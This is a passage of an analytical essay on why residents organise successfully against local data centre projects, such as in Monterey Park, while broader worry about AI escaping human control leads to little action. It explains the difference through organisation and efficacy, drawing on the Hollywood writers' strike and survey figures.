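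Organisation was another factor. In Monterey Park, a regional campaign group worked with neighbours who had formed No Data Center Monterey Park, and nobody formally campaigned against them. Elsewhere, according to the campaign group Data Center Resistance, the industry and its allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The group has an interest in saying so, but if the figure is even roughly right, money did not decide the result. People worried about loss of control also had money, including $63 million from Public First, but they lacked local groups with a particular building to stop.

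Efficacy fits the pattern best. Where the law allows it, a few residents can collect signatures, put a question to their neighbours and win a binding vote. In Monterey Park only another public vote can reverse the result, so the residents don't have to trust future councillors to uphold it. To act on loss of control, voters have to elect a candidate who might support a law. That law then needs 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who opposes it. Even a good American law would not bind a company in another country.

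Jobs fit this explanation too. Most workers have no direct way to stop an employer from using AI, but some do. Hollywood's writers went on strike for nearly five months in 2023, partly over AI, and won limits on how studios could use it. They could picture the harm no better than an accountant or a truck driver can, but they had a union, a contract to negotiate and scripts to withhold, which gave them organisation and efficacy.

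These explanations overlap, because people tend to organise where they think they can win, and winning is more likely when the remedy requires little sacrifice. Researchers could separate some of them by comparing towns that face similar projects in states that do and don't let residents put such questions on the ballot. If believing they can win matters most, residents who can't force a vote should be just as worried but do much less about it. A measure that let voters decide whether companies in their state may train the most powerful systems would be an even better test, since it would give them a direct way to act on a danger that people find hard to picture.

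People outside the United States are generally less worried about AI. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited about its growing use, compared with about 50% in the United States and 16% in South Korea. Americans are therefore a poor guide to how much other people worry, but the Dutch and Chilean campaigns suggest that people elsewhere also act most readily against a local project they can stop.

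A vote against a data centre may do very little to prevent loss of control, even when that is the voter's aim. A voter in Urbana who fears that AI will escape human control has helped to keep a data centre out of town, but the company that wanted to build it can train the same system somewhere else. Analysts quoted in Free Press Journal expect some projects to move to other states, and according to advice for investors in National Law Review, the new limits could make existing data centres more valuable. If enough places refused data centres, computing would become scarcer and AI development might slow, but about 40 towns are far too few for that.
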